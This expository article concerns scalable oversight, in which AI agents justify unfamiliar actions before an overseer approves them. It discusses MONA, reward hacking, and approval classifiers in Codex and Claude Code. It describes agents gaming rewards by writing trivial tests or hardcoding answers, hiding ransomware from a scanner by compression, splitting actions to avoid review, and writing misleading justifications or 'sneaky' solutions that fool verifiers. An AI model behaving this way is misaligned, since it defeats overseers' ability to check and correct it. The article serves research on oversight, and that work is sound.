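# Requiring AI agents to justify unfamiliar actions before approval

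## Why an overseer struggles to score an unfamiliar action

Developers train many AI agents by scoring their actions. An agent here is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that proposes and carries out actions such as writing code or operating a computer. The overseer, who sets the score, can be a person, a group, or another model. This works as long as the overseer can tell useful actions from useless or harmful ones. Scoring becomes difficult when the agent proposes an unfamiliar action, meaning one whose benefit the overseer cannot see from the action and the situation alone. One proposed remedy is to make the agent justify the action before the overseer approves it. This proposal belongs to scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on supervising systems whose work people can no longer easily check.

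The scores matter because reinforcement learning uses them to train the agent. The agent starts in some situation, called a state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. Training repeats this many times, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The reward can come long after the action. A chess move that gives up a queen earns nothing by itself, but if games containing the move tend to end in wins, training makes it more common. Most of the method's ability to produce long-range plans comes from this, and it works even if nobody understands the plan.

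Scoring usually goes wrong through reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward for behaviour that its designers would not want if they understood it. Designers cannot write down what a good conversation is, as they can with a win at chess, so they use a stand-in, such as user ratings, and the agent learns whatever raises it. Users tend to rate agreement highly, so chatbots trained on ratings can learn to tell people what they want to hear.

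*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) divides reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action, such as a flattering answer, earns a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps together to earn a high total reward. Multi-step hacks can be much harder to catch because there are more possible sequences than single actions, an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one, and a long sequence can end in a state that no human has seen. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that hacking may become more pronounced as models take on longer tasks, because a model can then exploit the reward through a series of intermediate actions.

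### An agent that sets its own exam

Farquhar and colleagues built an experiment called Test-driven Development to observe how a multi-step hack forms. The agent, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model, reads a short programming problem in plain English. It first writes ten test cases, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give, and then writes the program.

A separate, fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scores the tests by checking that each input is valid and each expected output is correct. It does not check coverage, meaning whether the ten tests together would catch a faulty program. The program's score is then the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for long code. The agent therefore helps determine its own score through tests that the overseer only partly checks.

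The researchers trained the agent with two methods, using identical rewards and ten runs for each. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the program also counted towards the tests that preceded it, which it did not in their alternative, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). For the first 300 to 400 training steps, both agents mostly got better at programming, though their tests had already begun to differ. For a problem that required capitalising the first and last letter of every word in a string, the ordinary agent tested single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space.

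By about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had found the hack. For a problem about sorting a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as input, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The tests were all correct, and the program passed them without sorting anything. Later in training, the agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. The MONA agent solved the sorting problem by calling Python's built-in sorting function.

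The ordinary agent earned a higher training reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did much worse on tests held out from that reward. Gemini was already good at problems like these, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, and they believe that this affected what it explored and learned. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce such a hack and that MONA can prevent it, but it is a poor guide to how often the hack would occur in practice. Ordinary training also produced multi-step hacks in a loan-review task and in a small grid-based game called Camera Dropbox, and MONA avoided them in both.

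### What the agent optimises

The difference between the two kinds of training fits in two formulas. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that picks, at each step $i$, the action

$$a_i = \arg\max_{a}\Big\{ r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^{2} r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_{T}\big]\Big\}$$

Here $a_i$ is the action with the highest total of present reward and expected discounted future reward. The state at step $i$ is $s_i$, $a$ is any action the agent could take there, and $r(s_i, a)$ is the reward for that action. The symbol $\arg\max_{a}$ means "the action that makes the following quantity largest". The sum in square brackets adds up the rewards of the later steps, from $r_{i+1}$ to the last, $r_T$. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward according to how far off it is. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over what might happen after action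 $a$, given the agent's later choices and how the environment responds.

MONA throws out the sum and puts the overseer's opinion in its place:

$$a_i = \arg\max_{a}\Big\{ r^{I}(s_i, a) + r^{A}(s_i, a)\Big\}$$

The term $r^{I}$ is the reward the action earns immediately. The term $r^{A}$ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without looking at what the action leads to. MONA is named for its short-sighted ("myopic") optimisation and far-sighted approval. A MONA agent can still carry out long plans, but the overseer has to supply the foresight. Designers can construct approval in many ways, from a person's rating to a hand-written formula, provided it doesn't depend on the action's real outcomes.

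An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the sorting problem. In the experiment, the score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose that ten varied tests and ten copies of a trivial test both get full marks for correctness, worth 0.1, and that the agent's program passes 70% of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones. With $\gamma = 1$ and no length penalty, ordinary training credits the varied tests with $0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8$ and the trivial tests with $0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1$, which gives the agent an incentive to write trivial tests. MONA removes that incentive by crediting the test-writing step with 0.1 in either case. MONA's score doesn't reward thorough tests either, since the overseer ignores coverage, but it gives the agent no reason to abandon the fairly sensible tests it wrote at first.

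Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could earn more by controlling that quantity directly. At any given step, an ordinary agent has such an incentive on every state and reward from then until the end of the task. A MONA agent has one only on the present state, the immediate reward and the approval, so it gains nothing by setting up a trick that would only bring reward later.

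A MONA agent is still rewarded for approval, so single-step hacks are still possible. The agent gains from any bad action that scores well on its own, and from making an action look better to the overseer than it is. In the programming task, the agent can write a program that recognises each of the ten test inputs and returns the expected answers from a list. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that their agent sometimes did this. The penalty for long code happened to make the trick a poor strategy.

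The practical argument for trading multi-step hacks for single-step ones is that a single action gives the agent fewer ways to undermine its own evaluation, and designers can choose steps small enough that no one step does much damage. This holds only if the steps are small enough for the overseer to judge. Multi-step hacks can also still occur under MONA. A sequence can look good to the overseer at every step and still add up to something bad, and an agent may have picked up goals of its own that lead it to plan a hack that training never rewarded.

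### Move 37

MONA relies heavily on the overseer's ability to judge one action at a time. The best-known example of experts failing at this is from the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program that Google DeepMind trained with reinforcement learning, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players. A commentator double-checked the screens in case of a mistake, according to an account on Google Arts & Culture. The move turned out to be critical to AlphaGo's win in that game.

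An observer at the time could not have judged whether Move 37 was good from its rarity or from AlphaGo's strength. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, in a statement that History of Information reproduces, but a move can also be rare because it is terrible. Anyone can play an original move by playing at random, as the account on Google Arts & Culture points out. Strong players also make mistakes. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) records that AlphaGo held a strong position in the fourth game until Lee played a brilliant 78th move, and that AlphaGo's next move was a mistake. An observer who had learned from Move 37 to trust AlphaGo's surprising moves would have been wrong about move 79.

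In Go, the rules settle who won, so training can correctly reinforce a move that nobody understands. Most tasks outside games have no such rules, and the reward itself may be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an incomprehensible strategy with a high reward may then be a good strategy that humans never discovered, or a bad one that took the agent into circumstances the reward was never designed for, where the reward came out too high. They do not think people can generally work out which has happened, or even notice that there is something to work out.

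There is also reason to be pessimistic about how many unfamiliar actions are good. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes how reward signals become highly unreliable once training moves into regions that the data barely covers, and how strong optimisation turns small flaws in a reward into systematic exploitation. Training favours strange actions with high scores rather than sampling them at random, and an action can score highly because of an error in the score. As optimisation gets stronger, a high score on a baffling action therefore becomes weaker evidence that the action is good.

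An overseer asked to approve an unfamiliar action may fail to see its value. An overseer scoring Move 37 when AlphaGo played it, without knowing how the game would end, would probably have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed MONA, think a MONA agent would find such a move difficult to learn, and perhaps impossible.

### Scoring down what the overseer does not understand

An overseer who cannot tell whether an unfamiliar action is brilliant or flawed can still follow the simple policy of giving a low score to any action whose benefit is not apparent.

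This policy is attractive because the overseer does not have to detect anything bad. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that learns to make money using a computer and discovers that it can do so by emailing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A scanner on outgoing code would catch this. But if the developers keep training the agent against the scanner with ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compression gets no extra reward, because the overseer sees no reason why compressed code would be better. This holds even if the overseer has never thought of compression as a way to hide something.

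If an overseer marks down every action it does not understand, the agent fails to learn the good ones among them. Let $p$ be the chance that such an action is good, $G$ the gain if it is good, and $L$ the loss if it is bad. Compared with sticking to familiar actions, approving all of these yields $pG - (1-p)L$ on average, so marking them down is better whenever $(1-p)L > pG$. Even if nine in ten are good, the overseer should mark them all down when the loss from a bad one is more than nine times the gain from a good one. For an agent that drafts code for a programmer to review, $L$ is probably small and the policy wastes many good ideas. For an agent that controls a company's bank accounts, $L$ could be large enough to justify the policy. In practice nobody knows $p$ with any confidence, which is a large part of the difficulty.

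Requiring justification rules out fewer good actions than it first appears to, because people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have come up with. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would expect to collect by taking over after the agent's action, then an agent that optimises the MONA objective perfectly earns at least as much as the expert does. So the policy does not limit the agent to the overseer's own level, but it does exclude actions whose merit the overseer cannot see even after examining them.

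An agent may be able to break some unfamiliar actions into smaller steps that an overseer can follow. A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues suggests telling human raters to score understandability as well as progress. Raters would then score a leap they cannot follow, even a correct one, below a longer series of understandable steps to the same conclusion. If such a series exists, the agent only needs more time, but if there is none, or it is too long for anyone to read, the agent has to give up the action.

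An overseer can score many good unfamiliar actions too low without getting any sign of the mistake. Low scores make the agent less likely to propose those actions again, and because the overseer doesn't score outcomes, later success can't correct the scores.

Farquhar and colleagues do not think this trade was a good one for the systems of 2025. They recommended against training those systems with MONA and advised developers to step up monitoring for reward hacking first, because developers could probably still detect and patch hacks before they did catastrophic harm. They intended MONA for much stronger future systems, whose hacks might escape detection or resist patching. They allowed for earlier exceptions, such as when a safety property is so important that even a low rate of disguised failures is intolerable and developers do not trust their monitor to catch every failure. Their advice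 assumes that developers can catch hacks, so it would stop applying whenever that was no longer true.

A cautious policy treats an unfamiliar action with no good reason behind it the same as one whose good reason the overseer hasn't heard. AlphaGo could only place stones on the board, but an agent built on a language model can write, so it might be able to explain before acting why an unfamiliar action will work. The overseer might then be able to count that explanation towards the score.

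## What the agent must explain and what the overseer scores

In the basic scheme, the agent produces an action together with a justification explaining why the action will lead to a good outcome. The overseer reads both and gives a score before anyone carries the action out. Training then uses that score as approval.

If $e$ stands for the text of the justification, the MONA formula becomes

$$(a_i, e_i) = \arg\max_{a,\,e}\Big\{ r^{I}(s_i, a) + r^{A}(s_i, a, e)\Big\}$$

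Approval $r^{A}$ now depends on the agent's justification as well as its action, and the agent looks for the pair that scores best. Training therefore shapes both, and the agent can raise its score by improving either one.

This form of the scheme goes back to an online exchange between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety. Christiano had written an essay on reward engineering, the work of turning what people want into a reward that can train an agent. In the comments, Dai asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale it didn't understand. Failing that, he suggested, the agent could attach its rationale as a hint for judging the action. Christiano objected that an overseer sometimes needs hints about why an action is bad, and that an agent can learn things from complicated patterns in its training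 data that no hint would expose.

Farquhar and colleagues write that a MONA agent could explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer assigns approval. They say this doesn't undermine the case for MONA but can make single-step reward hacking more likely. The action and the justification belong to the same step, so a misleading justification increases the agent's reward immediately.

The overseer also can't settle doubts by trying the action out and scoring the result, even if a different model finishes the task. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in their loan-review task, where the agent summarises an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decides from the summary alone. They built the data so that using nationality would raise the reward. When they scored each summary by the outcome of a separate, fixed model's decision, the agent learned to signal nationality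 through the summary's tone, and the fixed model's decisions came to depend on nationality. A justification can still cite earlier measurements.

### Switching off a cache before a sale

Suppose an agent runs an online shop's servers, and a sale starts at noon. The shop's cache stores finished product pages so that the database doesn't have to rebuild them for every visitor. At eleven, the agent proposes switching the cache off. This looks like a mistake to the overseer, an engineer at the shop, because traffic is about to jump and the cache protects the database. The engineer would give the action 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

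The agent makes three claims in its justification. Pages stay in the cache for six hours, so many customers would see the old prices all afternoon. The command that empties the cache failed twice this morning. In last week's load test, the database ran with the cache off and handled twice the traffic expected today.

The engineer hadn't thought about the old prices. The engineer can check the three claims against a setting, a log and a test report, and all three are correct. The engineer therefore raises the score to 0.8, and the agent switches the cache off. The score stays at 0.8 even if an unrelated fault brings the shop down at noon.

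Now suppose the agent writes the same justification, but last week's test ran with the cache on. The database has never carried that much traffic alone, so switching the cache off will probably crash the shop as the sale begins. An engineer who opens the test report sees the problem and returns the score to 0.2. An engineer who reads only the justification gives it 0.8, the same score as the true one, and that score also stays unchanged if the shop crashes at noon.

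The agent may not have intended to deceive anyone. It may have misread the report, or learned in training that proposals score well when they mention a load test.

### A hint, a payment or a gate

Designers can use the justification in three ways. It can serve only to help the overseer score the action. It can also earn or lose reward of its own, depending on what the overseer thinks of it. Or it can be a requirement, so that an unfamiliar action without an adequate justification gets a low score. Dai's two suggestions together amount to this requirement.

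The table applies each version to the cache, with invented numbers. The agent receives 0.3 for a justification the engineer accepts and minus 0.3 for one the engineer finds false. The gate's low score is 0.

| Justification for switching off the cache | Hint | Payment | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| True, and the engineer accepts it | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| False, and the engineer accepts it | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
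| False, and the engineer finds out | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |

The hint rewards actions that look good once the agent has explained them. The explanation earns nothing directly, but the agent still learns to write whatever raises the action's score. If the engineer catches a false justification, the agent gets the same 0.2 it would have got for writing nothing, so it loses nothing by trying. The gate has the same weakness, except that both scores are 0. It does push the agent harder to explain itself or choose a familiar action, because an unexplained action scores 0, the lowest score, instead of 0.2. Rewarding the explanation directly is the only version here that makes a detected falsehood worse than silence, but it also adds reward for a falsehood the engineer misses.

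A hint works badly when the truth would lower the score. Suppose the agent proposes restarting the shop's payment service, which looks sensible and would score 0.8. The restart would also lose every order in progress, but the agent does better by leaving this out, because mentioning it would drop the score to 0.3.

One response is to reward the agent for giving information, including unwelcome information. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, attributes to Christiano the idea of training an agent to maximise the overseer's evaluation plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. If the detail about lost orders earns 0.6 for informativeness, the agent gets $0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9$ for mentioning it and 0.8 for omitting it, so it has a reason to mention it.

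Because the agent also chooses the action, rewarding explanations can favor harmful actions. Restarting the service at four in the morning, when nobody is ordering, might score 0.85 with nothing to disclose. The agent would score higher by proposing the harmful restart and explaining the harm. A commenter on *Informed oversight*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, objects that if the reward includes information and the agent picks the action, training produces actions that are informative but not necessarily good.

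To fix this, Saunders proposes that the overseer score each action before reading its explanation, but after reading all earlier explanations, and reward the explanation only for information the overseer couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones. The first time the agent proposes the harmful restart and explains it, it receives 0.8 for the action and 0.6 for the explanation, or 1.4 in total. The second time, the overseer already knows about the lost orders, so it gives the action 0.3 and the explanation nothing, and the agent has no reason to keep proposing the restart.

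This depends on the overseer learning something general from each explanation, such as that restarts can lose unfinished work. Saunders also notes that training becomes harder when each type of explanation earns a reward only once, and that an agent may learn to take a deceptive action well before it learns to explain it. The repair also weakens the hint, because an overseer who scores the cache proposal before reading the justification gives it 0.2 even if the justification is true. The agent must then rely on the reward for new information until the overseer has learned enough to recognise such proposals as good.

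### What counts as a justification

A justification differs from a chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In its chain of thought, the shop's agent might consider emptying the cache by hand, delaying the sale and switching the cache off, and make some arithmetic mistakes. The agent writes the justification for the overseer, who scores it, and covers only the action it chose. It may also leave out a consideration that decided its choice in the chain of thought.

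An agent that explains an action afterwards can pick reasons to fit the outcome. If it explains at two o'clock why switching off the cache was right, it already knows how the sale went. Such an explanation may help engineers understand what happened, but it comes too late for approval.

A bare forecast comes at the right time but gives the overseer nothing to check. "Switching off the cache will increase sales" may be true, but the engineer can only trust it or not. In an example from Arbital, an agent fills in part of a Sudoku, and the overseer can't tell whether those numbers belong to any full solution. The agent's assurance that they do is only a forecast, whereas the completed grid is a justification because the overseer can check it in a minute.

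Dai wanted to allow something close to a forecast. He argued that the overseer only had to see that an action was good, so the agent could explain that the action works in practice and that the overseer should look for itself. Christiano replied that if the overseer accepts "well it worked, didn't it?", the agent may again know something the overseer doesn't, such as why the action only looked good. A justification can still include evidence from the past. The load test in the cache example is useful because it addresses a specific worry, that the database won't handle the load, and because the engineer can find out how the test was run.

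The scheme is a form of open consultancy, a setup used in research on how people and models judge AI advice. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer to a judge, with no opponent. The experimenter may assign the answer, including a wrong one, but in open consultancy the model chooses which answer to defend. Here, the question is what to do now, the answer is the proposed action, the argument is the justification, and the judge's verdict is the score.

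In open consultancy, the model chooses an answer and the judge hears arguments only for that answer, so the danger depends on both how often the model chooses badly and how persuasive it is. Training can affect both. An agent rewarded according to the verdict has an incentive to choose actions it can argue for well, which may not be the most useful ones. Experimenters can usually count the judge's mistakes afterwards because they know the right answer, but an overseer of unfamiliar actions often has no known answer to check against.

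### Which actions need a justification

The overseer could decide which actions count as unfamiliar, but it would have to look at every action first, which is slow when an agent takes thousands of steps a day. Letting the agent decide is quicker, but if unfamiliar actions need approval, the agent benefits from passing off an odd action as routine whenever its justification might fail. Designers could avoid this decision by requiring a justification with every action and letting the overseer open only the ones it needs, though the agent would then write many justifications for routine steps such as opening a file.

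Christiano raised a more basic difficulty, which is that an overseer can't accept only the actions it understands. Any action has many consequences the overseer understands and many it doesn't, and nobody can rule out that one of the unknown ones matters. If the agent had to justify every action the overseer didn't completely understand, it would have to justify all of them.

Asking whether the overseer can see the benefit is a narrower test that an overseer can actually apply, but it misses actions with an obvious benefit and a hidden harm. For example, the engineer immediately sees the benefit of restarting the payment service and so never asks for a reason.

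An agent could also avoid the trigger by splitting an unfamiliar action into familiar pieces. Instead of proposing to switch off the cache, the shop's agent could shorten the time that pages stay in it, then reduce its memory, then exclude product pages from it. Engineers often make changes like these, and each has a plausible benefit, but after all three the cache does almost nothing.

MONA doesn't reward the agent for planning such a sequence, but the agent could still produce one if each change looked slightly better to the engineer than leaving the settings alone.

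Making steps smaller doesn't necessarily help the overseer either. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step the largest unit they can evaluate accurately. They define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its surroundings that it could react to. They suspect several steps together are harder to evaluate than a single step of similar length, because the agent can change course after each response.

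Designers can also write rules against splitting one action into several. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier model checks risky actions before they run and allows or blocks them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier treats a chain of joined commands as one action. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier examines the program. Rules like these work well when the pieces clearly belong together. Three changes to a cache spread over a morning are harder to catch because each is legitimate by itself.

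### Coding agents at the edge of the sandbox

Some coding agents already have to give reasons before they act. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. It has to ask before running a command outside the sandbox, and OpenAI's instructions require it to include a one-sentence explanation in a field named "justification". The instructions appear in a change to Codex's public code titled *refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead (#7750)*.

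The user can answer the request or let a second Codex agent decide. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer sees a shortened transcript and the exact request, but not the first agent's hidden chain of thought. It can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. If it denies the request, it gives its reasons, and the first agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Codex interrupts the first agent after three denials in a row.

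The reviewer receives the justification as part of the request. A later OpenAI code change, *guardian initial feedback / tweaks (#13897)*, stopped the software from also repeating the justification as background when the agent retries a command. OpenAI instructs the reviewer to treat the planned action and its surrounding material as untrusted evidence, and to ignore anything in them intended to force approval.

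Codex uses a fixed list of triggers to decide which actions need approval, rather than measuring how unfamiliar they are. The triggers include commands that need to leave the sandbox, blocked network requests and edits outside permitted folders. A routine visit to a website can therefore require approval, while a strange and damaging edit inside a permitted folder does not. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the scale with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue without help.

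Users can weaken such a list. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox, even though a Python program can do almost anything on a computer. The researchers also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox.

Codex's approval differs from MONA's. The reviewer decides whether one command may run while someone is using the agent. It considers mainly the risk and what the user asked for, not how useful the command will be. In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues don't compare reviews with and without the one-sentence justification, so this figure doesn't show whether the justification helps.

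In Claude Code, the classifier that approves actions sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but nothing the agent writes about those commands. Anthropic removes that text so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the output of the agent's tools, partly because outsiders can plant instructions there. When Anthropic included both the agent's messages and the tool output, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. This is some evidence against letting an approver read the agent's reasons, but the set held only 52 actions, and because Anthropic added both kinds of text at once, the tool output may have caused the drop.

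The classifier also loses information this way. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent names one, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. The deployed version still let through 17% of the overeager actions. In the cases Anthropic examined, this was mostly because the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic was satisfied enough to make auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans from 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

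A classifier of this kind would probably block the shop's agent from switching off the cache, because its input would be a request to keep the shop running through the sale, followed by a command to remove the database's main protection. Blocking the command would prevent a crash if the agent's justification was false, but customers would see the old prices all afternoon if it was true.

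## What a justification can make visible to the overseer

The engineer at the online shop had not thought about old prices staying in the cache, but could confirm the problem within minutes once the agent pointed it out. The case for requiring justifications depends on this difference in effort. An agent may have to search through thousands of settings, logs and possible consequences to find a good reason that an overseer can check by opening a single file. Overseers who can check reasons can therefore rightly approve some actions they would never have thought of.

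Computer scientists know many problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. A network of 100 points has about $5 \times 10^{47}$ possible colourings, and every known method for finding a valid one can become impractically slow on large networks. Checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each link once.

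The advantage applies only to showing that something exists. A valid colouring proves that there is one, but a faulty colouring doesn't rule out a valid one. Similarly, an agent can demonstrate an action's benefit by pointing to it, but it usually has no short way to show that the action has no harmful side effects.

### How good a check has to be

Let $p$ again be the chance that an unfamiliar action is good, $G$ the gain if it is good and $L$ the loss if it is bad. Now suppose the overseer reads a justification for each action, and accepts it for a fraction $t$ of the good actions and a fraction $f$ of the bad ones. Approving the actions whose justifications it accepts pays when

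$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t}{f} > \frac{L}{G}$$

A justification helps the overseer only through the ratio $t/f$, where $t$ is the share of good actions whose justifications the overseer accepts and $f$ is the share for bad actions. Suppose half of the unfamiliar actions are good, and the harm from a bad one is nine times the benefit of a good one. Without justifications, the overseer should refuse them all. If it accepts the justifications for 90% of the good actions and 5% of the bad ones, good actions outnumber bad ones 18 to 1 among those accepted, and it should approve them. If it accepts 30% of the bad ones, the odds are only 3 to 1, and it should still refuse. Better writing doesn't change the ratio if it raises both acceptance rates by the same factor.

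Several conditions must hold for $t$ to be much larger than $f$. Fok and Weld draw on the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos, who listed four conditions under which one group member can demonstrate a correct answer to the others. The group needs a shared language or mathematical system, and it needs enough information to settle the question. The members who couldn't find the answer must know enough to recognise it, and the member who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. In the shop, the engineer knows what a load test is and can open the report. The agent's motivation is the weak point, because it has to come from training.

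Before approving an action, the overseer also has to judge whether the checked facts are enough to make it good. The agent's three claims about the cache could all be true, and switching it off could still be wrong, for instance if that also logged out every customer.

### From proof to bare assurance

Justifications differ in how much checking they allow. The table grades them from strongest to weakest, with examples from the shop.

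| Justification | Example | What the engineer can do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A rewritten pricing program gives the same prices as the old one for every input | Run a proof checker | Whether the shop wants the same prices |
| Claim that a test or record can settle | The database handled twice today's traffic with the cache off | Read the report or repeat the test | Whether the claim is enough to make the action good |
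| Argument to follow | Refunds for wrong prices would cost more than slow pages | Judge each step | Mistakes the engineer misses |
| Appeal to similar past cases | The last four sales went well with the cache off | Look up those sales | Whether today is similar, and whether they really went well |
| Bare assurance | Switching the cache off is the right decision | Trust the agent or not | Everything |

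A formal proof lets an overseer check a claim without understanding why it is true. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, which he found with the company's AI model Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

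The certification rests on four checks. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully. Two programs confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the raw proof. Only the first check needed mathematical judgement, and nobody had to read the 17 million lines.

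Understanding the proof is much harder. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own machine checks finished without errors on 21 November. His 265-page guide for human readers, dated a day later, still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Alpöge's written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and cites a Quanta Magazine prediction that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

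An overseer could approve an action by checking a formal proof if someone could state formally what makes the action good. Mathematicians agreed on a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis without having a proof, but nobody has such a statement for "useful to the shop". Formal proof can therefore settle parts of a justification, such as whether two programs give the same prices, but the overseer has to judge the rest.

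### Checking a part of the claim

Most claims about actions have no formal proof, and an overseer may lack time to check every detail. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses when a person can rely on checking only some of the details. In its example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements against fixed records. If there are $J$ requirements, each check exposes a faulty schedule with probability at least $1/J$.

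That is weak protection against a single hidden error. With 20 requirements and one conflict, the organiser would have to check 19 different requirements for a 95% chance of finding it. Some claims allow far better checks. Freivalds' check, for example, tests whether a model has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly. A person multiplies a random column of zeros and ones by the original tables in turn, then by the claimed product, and compares the results. Each round misses a wrong product at most half the time, so five rounds miss at most one in 32.

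Extra checks also make it more likely that a true claim will be rejected, because the person may make a mistake on any of them. If the model answers adequately and the person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim has about a 77% chance of passing five checks and about a 36% chance of passing twenty. Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees for both kinds of error, but using them requires figures, specific to each application, for how often a check misses a false claim and how often people make mistakes.

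Their guarantee against false claims also has to hold however the model answers, and choosing the requirement at random ensures that it does. In the cache example, the agent chooses the evidence, so the engineer who opens the load test report has checked one claim thoroughly but has not sampled the possible problems at random. To get the same protection, the engineer would also need to check things the agent didn't mention.

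### When explanations have helped people

Fok and Weld argue that explanations of AI advice improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the advice. They compiled 29 results from earlier studies and checked whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The team did better in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better when the person saw just the AI's recommendation and confidence score, without an explanation.

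Highlighting the evidence for an AI's answer can be enough for a reader to check it in one task but not in another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted source, the reader can confirm the answer. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the words "special effects wowed me", the reader still has to read the whole review, because it may end by calling the film terrible.

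Fok and Weld already knew the studies' results when they classified the explanations, so the neat division is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In a 2024 fact-checking study that Zhang and colleagues cite, explanations from a language model made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one model questioned another about difficult exam questions. Answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others. The simulations involved no people, so they provide little evidence about human overseers.

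Fok and Weld note that one drawn path is enough to show that a maze has a way out. But they expect one path to be little help in deciding which of three exits is closest, because the person would need to see the shortest path to each exit. Approval depends on how useful an action is, so the engineer also has to compare options. The agent's justification shows that switching off the cache would fix the old prices, but the engineer also needs to know how that compares with emptying the cache by hand or delaying the sale.

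### Training a model to write solutions that others can check

An agent can be right and still give reasons that people struggle to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

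To prevent this, the researchers trained the model, which they called the prover, alongside a verifier, a model built with about a thousandth of the computing power. In each round, they trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained the prover in two roles. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and with incorrect solutions in the "sneaky" role. The next verifier learned from these solutions, so tricks that had fooled an earlier verifier tended to stop working.

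The false solutions became subtler over time. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution from the third round multiplies by five both times and gets 75 for the father's age instead of 45. Its arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to go back to the problem to see the mistake.

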